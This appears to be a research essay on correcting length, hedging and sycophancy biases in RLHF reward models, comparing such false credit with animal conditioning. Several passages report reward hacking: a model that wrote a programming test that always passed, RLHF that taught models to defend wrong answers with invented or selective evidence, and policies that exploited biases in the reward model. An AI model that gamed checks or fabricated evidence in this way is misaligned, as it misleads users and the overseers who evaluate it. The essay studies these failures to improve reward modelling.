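New labels are expensive, and they don't help if the raters share the bias. Researchers have therefore tried to remove particular biases more directly, by changing the preference pairs, changing how the reward model learns from them, adjusting a finished reward model, or limiting how far they optimize a policy against its scores. Most of these repairs work on the test their designers chose, but they are less reliable once a policy is trained to maximize the reward model's scores.

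### Changing the training pairs

If length and quality usually occur together, one remedy is to write pairs in which they don't. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini produce two kinds of counterfactual pair. Some pairs have the same meaning but different lengths, for example because the rewrite adds filler. Others have about the same length but different content, for example because the rewrite omits details or alters facts.

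Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. A reward model ranked each pair, then ranked it again with rewrites that changed the length of one answer. If more than half of the rewrites reversed the ranking, they counted the pair as biased. They found that 47% of the pairs were biased. When the model ranked a long answer A above a short answer B, but ranked B higher once A was cut to B's length, they added the shortened A and B to the training data, with B marked as better. They also added pairs in which A was marked as better than an equally long but worse version of A.

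The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter reward model before and after training on about 412,000 of these new pairs. The first row uses votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other four use the parts of the original RewardBench.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
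| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |

Guessing would score about 50% on every row. The repaired model mostly no longer prefers longer answers, but it also barely prefers better ones on these tests. Kim and colleagues conclude that the repair did not harm general performance, because the RewardBench average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. But that average includes a 23-point drop on ordinary chat, the only part where the original model did well.

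The policy improved more than one would expect from these figures. With the repaired reward model, its answers were 45% shorter, and its win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. A reward model can apparently rank a benchmark's answers poorly and still be useful for ranking a policy's own answers, because the two tasks are different.

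I worry more about the new labels. The label that B is better than the shortened A comes from a reward model's reversed ranking, and no person checked it. If people had chosen A for its content, training on the new pair teaches the opposite of what they wanted.

Developers can also balance or filter the original data, but this can overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers weakened the link between score and length. The balancing also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

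The worked example of the Bradley-Terry model shows how overcorrection can happen. If curated data makes an answer that is one unit longer than an otherwise equal one win only 35% of the time, the weight on each extra unit of length is ln(0.35/0.65), or about −0.62. A right answer four units longer than a wrong one then loses 2.5 points for length, more than the 2.2 it gains for being correct. Something similar probably happened to AllenAI's reward model, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity. It often ranked short wrong maths solutions above long right ones.

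### Separating quality from everything else

Another approach changes what the reward model has to learn. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the network's internal representation of each answer into two parts. The scoring layer receives only the first part, and the second is meant to hold features that shouldn't affect the score, such as length.

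The training objective encourages this split in three ways. It limits how much information the first part can carry. It trains a second scoring layer to predict the raters' choices from the second part, while training the rest of the network to make that prediction fail. It also requires the two parts together to contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation, so the network can't simply discard information.

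Accuracy rose from 67.9% with an ordinary reward model to 70.1% on maths, and from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue. On datasets unlike the training data, it rose by 2.6 points for both maths and dialogue. However, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on one collection of harder maths problems.

Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious cue by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. So when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of both kinds of answer had it. Compared with training and testing on clean data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points and the new model's by 1.7. The researchers call this a test of sycophancy, but a fixed opening phrase is a much simpler cue than agreement with a user's mistake.

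It isn't obvious why the method resisted the phrase so well. Nothing in the objective identifies the phrase as spurious. Because the phrase predicts the raters' choices, the objective favors encoding it in the part that the scoring layer receives and discourages encoding it in the other part. The limit on information may explain much of the resistance, since InfoRM, an earlier method that uses such a limit without the split, lost only 4.0 points.

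In another test, however, training with InfoRM made a policy much worse at maths. The policy solved 66.9% of the problems before training and only 48.0% afterwards. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model and with Yang and colleagues' own model solved 67.8% and 74.0%. Yang and colleagues were testing InfoRM as a rival to their own method, so its inventors might have got better results from it. Still, InfoRM ranked maths answers with 66.1% accuracy, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%, and this small difference did not predict the 20-point gap between the policies trained with them.

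Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to strengthen a useful signal instead of suppressing a bad one. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer. This should be easier when the answer addresses the question, whatever its style. Adding the decoder's error to the reward model's training objective raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

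The decoder preferred an original answer to a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at distinguishing answers people chose from those they rejected. It seems to measure relevance, which is only part of quality. It also causes safety problems, because refusals of harmful requests appear off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the decoder's signal when the chosen answer appears much less relevant than the rejected one.

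### Correcting a finished reward model

Some methods reduce bias without retraining the reward model. The calibration method of Huang and colleagues estimates the average score at each answer length and subtracts it. Fein and colleagues instead edit the network's internal activity just before the scoring layer.

To find the direction that represents length, they average this activity over long correct answers, do the same for short correct answers, and take the difference. Scaling the difference to a length of 1 gives a direction $p$. If an answer produces activity $h$, the corrected activity is

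$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how much of the activity lies along the length direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that part to remove. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it, which is called null-space projection.

For example, suppose the activity is (3, 4), the length direction is (1, 0), and the scoring layer's weights are (−0.5, 1). The original score is −1.5 + 4 = 2.5. After the correction, the activity is (0, 4) and the score is 4. If the first weight were +0.5, the score would fall from 5.5 to 4. The same operation removes either a penalty or a bonus for length, so nobody has to know in advance which one the model has.

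Fein and colleagues tried this on the maths solutions where the newer models had given lower scores for extra words. The table also lists accuracy on RewardBench 2, to show how much the repair reduces it.

| Reward model | Verbose correct solution wins, before | After | RewardBench 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | 79.8% | 77.9% |
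| Skywork Qwen 8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 89.4% | 89.5% |

The newer models became better at recognising long correct solutions, and their accuracy on concise ones changed by less than a point. DeBERTa dropped to about chance because it had relied only on length. Scores on RewardBench 2 fell by at most about two points. That is a good result, though "no significant degradation" is a fairly weak claim because Fein and colleagues' statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points.

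The method also reduced the effect of hedging. After the correction, hedging the correct answers changed the four newer models' accuracy by less than two points, compared with more than 20 before. But the models then penalised needless hedging too little. On maths questions it could answer, the larger Llama-based Skywork model had always preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one. After the correction, it did so only 60% of the time.

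How much to remove depends on the model. In the test with confidence labels, full removal raised the correlation between Skywork Qwen 8B's preferred label and its ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing 1.5 times as much reduced it to 0.01. For the larger Llama-based Skywork model, even full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

### Why agreement is harder to remove

The same method failed on sycophancy. After Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreeing with the user, AllenAI's model accepted 36% of wrong suggestions on general academic questions, down from 50%. But on questions it had been getting wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 83% to 37%. On maths, it accepted more wrong suggestions than before.

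A simple classifier trained on the reward models' internal activity helps explain the difference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at telling long answers from short ones, depending on the reward model. After the researchers removed one direction from the activity, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.77. The classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at telling agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, even before any direction was removed.

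Agreement is a fault only when the user is mistaken. An animal that gets food after a noise or a light, but not after both, faces a similar problem, because no pair of separate weights for the noise and the light can represent the rule. Deleting agreement from the reward model treats helpful and harmful agreement alike. A better repair would have to make the model use the information it already has about the answer, which is much harder than deleting a direction.

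The correction that helped AllenAI's model with long maths solutions also raised the correlation between the model's scores and response length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. This increase could be a repair or a new bias, depending on what the extra words contain.

### Corrections that fail under selection

A correction can remove a bias from a test set but leave it in place where it matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* compared the calibration method with null-space projection on the same five reward models. Each model chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. The prompts were school maths problems and everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The table gives absolute correlations, averaged across the models.

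| Measure | No correction | Calibration | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and length, same everyday prompt | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Score and length, same maths problem | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Selected maths answers that were correct | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration reduced the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled everyday answers across prompts. But it increased the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers that selection compares.

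The earlier example of essays and trivia shows how this can happen. Suppose the essays average 500 words and the trivia answers 100. The four-point gap between their scores looks like a trend of one point per 100 words. Subtracting that trend lowers the score of a 600-word essay by one point relative to an equally good 500-word essay, which creates a bias against length that the reward model didn't have.

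Calibration left four of the five models favouring shorter answers on everyday prompts and all five favouring longer ones on maths. The maths result probably arose because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so longer answers score lower overall. The worst case was AllenAI's model, whose selected maths answers fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

Removing the length direction worked better, but not in every case. After this correction, the everyday answers that AllenAI's model selected won only 46.2% of comparisons with its earlier selections. The two papers share authors, so the inventors of direction removal were comparing their own method with a competing one, calibration. They ran calibration at a fixed setting, and tuning it for each reward model might have narrowed the gap.

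### Staying close to familiar answers

A reward model's worst errors tend to involve unusual answers, so a developer can subtract a penalty for being unusual from each score. In the earlier example of a policy with three possible answers, the worst answer was rare but scored highest. Suppose it scores 3 and appears 2% of the time, while the other two score 2 and 1 and appear 49% of the time each. If the penalty is half of $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is how often the policy gives that answer, the common answers lose 0.36 each and the rare one loses 1.96. The better common answer then scores highest, with 1.64 against 1.04 for the rare one.

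An excellent but rare answer would lose the same 1.96 points. The penalty also does little to discourage a spurious feature that is already common, such as a few extra sentences. RLHF usually includes a similar penalty for moving too far from the original model, but that penalty didn't prevent the failure in the next experiment.

### When a length penalty moves the bias

When developers suppress one bias, training can increase another, a problem that gives *Reward Bias Substitution* its name. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with the larger Llama-based Skywork reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version four times.

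| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held up. But the policy got many more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

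The researchers call this overconfidence, but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only four. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Training without the penalty left accuracy and stated confidence almost unchanged, which shows that the penalty caused the damage.

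Their explanation is that cutting words removes hedges, which reward models already tend to dislike. This is plausible, but they did not measure hedging or test whether the reward model's preference for confidence had more influence after the penalty.

Correlations between features make side effects like this likely. Consider the idealised form of RLHF with optimisation strength $\beta$, and suppose the reward model's score is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, each measured in standard deviations. If a developer removes a weight $w$ on length, the average of another feature changes by

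$$\Delta = -\beta\, w\, \rho$$

where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length in the original policy's answers. Let $\beta$ and $w$ both be 1. If confident answers tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.3, removing the bonus for length raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If better answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5, quality falls by 0.5. The reward model doesn't even have to reward confidence for the first of these to happen.

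A standard benchmark can't reveal this, because it uses a fixed set of answers whose correlations may differ from those in the policy's own answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with four hypothetical policies that share the same reward model, correction and test data. Two policies improve, one of them with a side effect. The other two get worse, one because another bias grows and one because of overcorrection. The test data couldn't distinguish these four cases even if the true quality of every answer were known.

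The remedy is to optimise against the reward model before and after the repair, then compare the quality and other features of the resulting answers. The researchers surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with all of these results reported. For twelve, the published results showed that answers improved under optimisation, but didn't cover enough other features to rule out a side effect.

It is hard to know which features to check. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute, those endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, which found that the same Skywork reward model rewarded triple spaces between words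 and an invented quotation from a named official. Few developers would have thought to check for triple spaces, and OpenAI had no reason to look for goblins until somebody noticed them.

### Rubrics, judges and checkable answers

Some developers replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. This makes it clearer what earns credit, but the scores can still favor longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria, and answers grew longer during training. Criteria for what an answer should avoid showed no such link with length. If each extra paragraph might satisfy another criterion and no criterion penalizes padding, a model can expect to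 score higher by writing more.

A language model can also reason about two answers before judging them. It might notice a mistake that a scalar reward model misses, but it can still apply the wrong standard. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparison, language-model judges favoured sycophantic answers much more than people did. A judge that weighs evidence also rewards the policy for supplying evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of the answers more after this training, though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. A reasoning judge that can't look up the evidence could make the same mistake.

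Checking answers with a program avoids more of the problem. Comparing final answers with the known solutions would have given InfoRM's policy no credit for wrong ones, however well written. But a policy may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, as when Zhao and colleagues' model wrote a programming test that always passed.

Length is also a problem when models are trained by reinforcement learning to reason. They tend to write longer and longer chains of reasoning, and they need some of that length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2026) in which a constant penalty on length made the reasoning collapse and performance worsen. A program that confirms the answer to a maths problem also can't check whether a student would understand the explanation, so developers who care about that still need a rater or a learned evaluator.

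## Do brains and reward models make the same mistake?

Animals and reward models can make the same mistake when two features always occur together in training. Neither can learn from that training which feature matters, so both may come to rely on the useless one. The strongest reason to expect this is that they learn by nearly the same rule. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff proposed a rule for training adaptive networks in 1960, 12 years before Rescorla and Wagner published theirs for animals. In 1981, Sutton and Barto pointed out that the two are essentially identical.

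Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, set the rules side by side. Engineers call theirs the least-mean-squares rule because it leads to the weights with the smallest average squared error. It changes the weight of input $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \beta\,(d - o)\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the input, $o$ is the network's output, $d$ is the output it should have given, and $\beta$ is the learning rate. Let $a_i$ be 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and let $d$ be 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't. The result is Rescorla and Wagner's rule.

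Gluck and Bower also tested the rule on people. Students read charts listing the symptoms, such as stomach cramps, of 250 invented patients and guessed which of two invented diseases each patient had. One disease was much rarer than the other. The rule predicts that people will overestimate how strongly the symptom that best indicates the rare disease points to it, and the students did. Several rival theories of how people learn categories did not predict this.

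A reward model's training has the same form. The desired output is 1, the actual output is the probability that the model gives to the raters' choice, and each input is the difference between the two answers on one feature. However, the probability comes from a logistic function rather than a simple sum. Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, showed that the animal and network rules still match with a logistic output if that output represents the share of the maximum association that the network has learned.

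### One example for both

Suppose a light and a tone always appear together, and food follows 80% of the time. Suppose also that raters compare pairs of answers in which one is a unit more accurate and a unit longer, and they choose that one 80% of the time. Food depends only on the light, and the raters' choices depend only on accuracy.

| | Light and tone | Accuracy and length |
|---|---|---|
| What the training data determine | The weights add up to 0.8 | The weights add up to ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 |
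| Weights if both start at zero and learn equally fast | 0.4 each | 0.69 each |
| Correct weights | Light 0.8, tone 0 | Accuracy 1.39, length 0 |
| Prediction from the useless feature alone | Food follows the tone 40% of the time | The longer of two equally accurate answers wins 67% of the time |
| Useless feature's weight after one corrective trial | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The animal's corrective trial is a tone with no light and no food, and the reward model's is a pair of equally accurate answers of different lengths that raters call a tie. Both calculations use a learning rate of 0.2. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) applies this kind of correction to preference training. It analyses how each tie changes a model's reliance on spurious features, then chooses which ties to train on from a fixed pool.

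The same mistake also occurs in ordinary linear regression. Gluck and Bower note that the rule settles on the same weights as regression does. For example, an economist can't separate the effects of two measures on house prices if the two measures always rise together. The shared rule explains why animals and reward models both make this mistake, but it is weak evidence that they are alike in other ways.

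### Learned predictors and innate teachers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a theory of the brain that makes brains and reward models look more alike. According to a sympathetic researcher's essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his theory, evolution largely fixed the steering subsystem, which produces innate reactions and the signals that train the learning subsystem.

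A person can feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, even though the steering subsystem cannot represent such a colleague. Byrnes explains this with hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as crying or goosebumps, from what the person is thinking. One of them predicts valence, which is roughly how good or bad the thought is overall. This predictor is a learned evaluator, and its teaching signal comes from the innate circuits.

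In Byrnes's account, credit goes by default to whatever thought is active when the signal arrives. Someone who receives warm praise while thinking about their new shoes may come to feel better about the shoes. The innate circuits signal that something good has happened, but not why. Simply deciding that the shoes had nothing to do with the praise doesn't retrain the predictor.

This fits food aversions well, since people develop them even when they know that chemotherapy, not the food, made them sick. It fits evaluative conditioning less well, because beliefs about a pairing affect how much people's liking changes. But a belief might have this effect by changing what the person thinks about during the pairing.

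Having many predictors could also explain why rats associate illness with tastes. If the predictor of nausea mainly received information about tastes, it would have little chance to link nausea to a light. Rats can also learn which of two rewards a sound predicts, which suggests that the brain makes several separate predictions. A typical reward model, by contrast, outputs a single score.

The *Asterisk* essay offers some biological evidence for the theory. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one might expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so a reward signal can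 depend on a learned memory.

These findings are consistent with the theory but don't test it very directly. The hypothalamus also controls hunger, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for those functions alone. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes also didn't develop it to explain today's reward models. He expects future AI systems to have a more brain-like design and doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence.

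### Where the two cases differ

An animal's teaching signal comes from its body. Food relieves hunger and poison causes illness, however appealing either one looked beforehand. A reward model learns from raters' judgements, which length, confidence or formatting may have influenced. This makes false credit more likely in a reward model, because the labels can contain the mistake before training starts. Bodily signals can mislead too, as when rats blamed saccharin for the effects of X-rays. But raters can judge things that no bodily signal measures, such as whether a proof is correct.

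Animals partly choose their own data, which can help them separate cues that usually occur together. In the earlier example, correcting the tone's weight took about 2,200 trials because the tone sounded alone in only one trial in a hundred. An animal that encountered it alone in one trial in ten would need about 220. Choice can also keep an error from being corrected, as when a rat avoids saccharin and so doesn't learn that it is harmless.

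A reward model can't look for comparisons that would show which feature matters, so unless someone supplies them, it is more likely than an exploring animal to keep crediting the wrong feature. Engineers can remove much of this disadvantage by writing counterfactual pairs, which separate features more cleanly than most animals' ordinary experience does. However, the policy trained with the reward model then produces more of whatever the model wrongly scores highly.

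An animal's mistakes usually have consequences for it sooner than a reward model's mistakes are noticed. If pecking cancels a pigeon's food, a pigeon that pecks loses the food on that same trial. This early penalty makes harmful errors rarer, although some pigeons keep pecking anyway, and a harmless ritual may persist because the animal loses so little by it. A reward model loses nothing by giving a bad answer a high score. Developers may notice the error only after they have trained a policy, and ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread for months before OpenAI traced them to a reward. This delay makes a reward model more likely to keep rewarding spurious cues.

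Rats have a built-in tendency to associate illness with tastes. This makes them less likely to pick the wrong cause when a food made them ill, and more likely to when something else did. Reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built on, but nothing comparable restricts them to plausible reasons for a rater's choice, so they can learn to reward an opening phrase or a triple space as easily as a correct fact.

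*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tries to add such a restriction by asking people to give a reason for each choice. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. The method splits the reward into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the choice by itself, while the remainder can hold other information about the task. This should make false credit rarer if people know why they chose an answer. If they chose the longer answer for its length but say they chose it for its accuracy, the method could train the model on the wrong reason.

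Animals also keep learning as they act, so they rely on a false cue a little less each time it fails. Developers usually keep a reward model fixed while they train a policy against it, so the ten-thousandth padded answer gets the same undeserved bonus as the first. More generally, the *Asterisk* essay notes that no current AI system learns fully continuously. Continued learning makes lasting errors rarer, but it also means that new coincidences can mislead the animal. A reward model trained once on a large dataset is less exposed to short runs of coincidence.

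### Objections to the comparison

Animals in conditioning experiments have to connect events over time. A pigeon has to learn that a light signals coming food, and a rat has to connect its illness with a drink it had hours earlier. A reward model scores two finished answers with every word already available. Skinner's explanation depended on which movement came just before the food, and reward model training has no equivalent of that timing. The closest equivalent of his accidental reinforcement is an irrelevant feature that happens to appear in more of the chosen answers.

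The similarity between the rules also matters less if animals don't learn mainly by Rescorla and Wagner's rule. On the retrospective account, getting the reward without the cue corrects an error more lastingly than getting the cue without the reward. This distinction has no clear counterpart in a preference pair, because when a short answer beats a long one, the pair contains both length without approval and approval without length.

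People sometimes consider how paired things are related. When a brand is paired with a smile, for example, their liking for the brand changes more if they think it caused the smile. An ordinary preference label doesn't contain this causal information. The language model inside a reward model may encode a great deal about cause and effect, but training only requires it to predict which answer was preferred.

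Two learners can behave differently even if they use the same learning rule. Rescorla and Wagner's rule describes how associations change but not how an animal turns them into behaviour. Dawson found that this gap matters for overexpectation, in which two cues that each predict the full reward separately are then presented together with the same reward. Their combined prediction is too high, so both should lose strength. Dawson's network with a logistic output function failed to reproduce this loss, but a network with a bell-shaped output function succeeded, although both used the same general learning rule.

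The rule also doesn't explain some of what protects animals. For example, Gluck and Bower note that an animal that has experienced a cue and an outcome at unrelated times is later very slow to connect them. A reward model's large network adds further complications because it has to learn its features as well as their weights. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) reversed misleading cues in networks trained with different update rules, which are methods of adjusting the weights, and found that some failures occurred under all the rules while others depended on which one the network used.

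### Direct tests in neural networks

Nobody appears to have published a test of Kamin's blocking design on a language-model reward model, or a comparison of how such a model learns about a feature on its own and alongside another feature. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of neural network.

Dawson tried Kamin's design on small networks with a single logistic output. Networks that had first learned about one cue gave an average response of 0.76 to the added cue, compared with 0.81 for networks that had skipped the first stage. Although these responses were close, the added cue's weight was −0.03 in a typical blocked network and 0.77 in a typical control. The blocked network still responded strongly because a constant input, which represents the experimental chamber, had gained a weight of 1.11, enough to produce a response of 0.75 by itself. An evaluator can therefore give something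 a high score even when the feature being tested adds nothing to that score, so a researcher needs to compare scores with and without the feature.

Dawson's networks also differed from the animals that relied less on a faint cue after a conspicuous one was added. In one simulation, the faint cue instead blocked learning about the conspicuous one, which gained a weight of only 0.02, as Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts.

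*Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reproduced blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation in a network with a more brain-like design. When the input from one cue was made stronger, that cue consistently got more of the credit. This resembles the availability effect that Hermann and colleagues found in ordinary networks. But the brain-like network was built to model conditioning, so its success is weaker evidence about networks built for other purposes.

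Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, tested models closer to those behind chatbots. Attention lets a language model use earlier parts of a text. Some versions, called linear attention, store associations in memory as the model reads. The simplest version adds each new association, while another, DeltaNet, stores only the prediction error. Qiao showed that DeltaNet's update is exactly Rescorla and Wagner's rule.

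The match gives a formula for blocking. If a cue is paired with an outcome $n$ times at a learning rate of $\alpha$ before a second cue joins it, the second cue's credit falls by a fraction

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^n$$

compared with a control. Ten pairings at a rate of 0.2 give 0.89, which agrees with the earlier calculation for Kamin's rats.

Qiao then trained small models to remember associations in general and tested them on Kamin's design, which they had never seen. On a scale where 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking, single-layer models scored 0.084 with DeltaNet's rule and 0.002 with the simplest rule. On a second test, they scored 0.103 and 0.017 respectively. Softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, scored 0.014 on that test and showed essentially no blocking. Models with DeltaNet's rule therefore still showed blocking after training, but far less than the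 formula predicts for an idealised memory.

Unlike in animals, extinguished responses in Qiao's models didn't return by themselves after a break. The largest average recovery in any setting was 0.29%. These results concern what a model learns from a single text while its weights stay fixed. A reward model's bias toward length or lists comes from training that changes the weights, so the lack of blocking in softmax attention doesn't show whether features compete for credit during that training.

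In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of conditioning in a learned evaluator. They trained an image network to predict how pleasant people find a picture, on a scale from 1 to 9. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.4. They then had it predict the ratings of very unpleasant pictures shown next to a striped patch tilted at 45 degrees, and of very pleasant pictures shown next to a patch tilted at 135 degrees.

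| Patch shown alone | Score before pairing | Score after pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees, paired with unpleasant pictures | 5.37 | 2.31 |
| 135 degrees, paired with pleasant pictures | 5.48 | 8.01 |

The pleasant pictures had an average human rating of 8.09, so the patch beside them ended up with almost the same score. The scores of patches at similar angles also changed, and the effect was weaker when a patch appeared in a different part of the image. When Leem and colleagues randomised the pictures' ratings, the patches did not acquire this association.

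This looks much like evaluative conditioning, and the network learned from people's ratings, as a reward model learns from people's choices. The error was reasonable given the network's training, because the patch always indicated the correct rating, while predictions from the pictures alone were often wrong. Using the patch therefore reduced the network's prediction error. A person looking at a soft drink beside some puppies usually has no rating to predict, and the liking they acquire is much weaker. The experiment shows that a learned evaluator can give false credit to a neutral pattern. It doesn't show whether an earlier cue would have blocked this, because it didn't include a second cue that already predicted the ratings.
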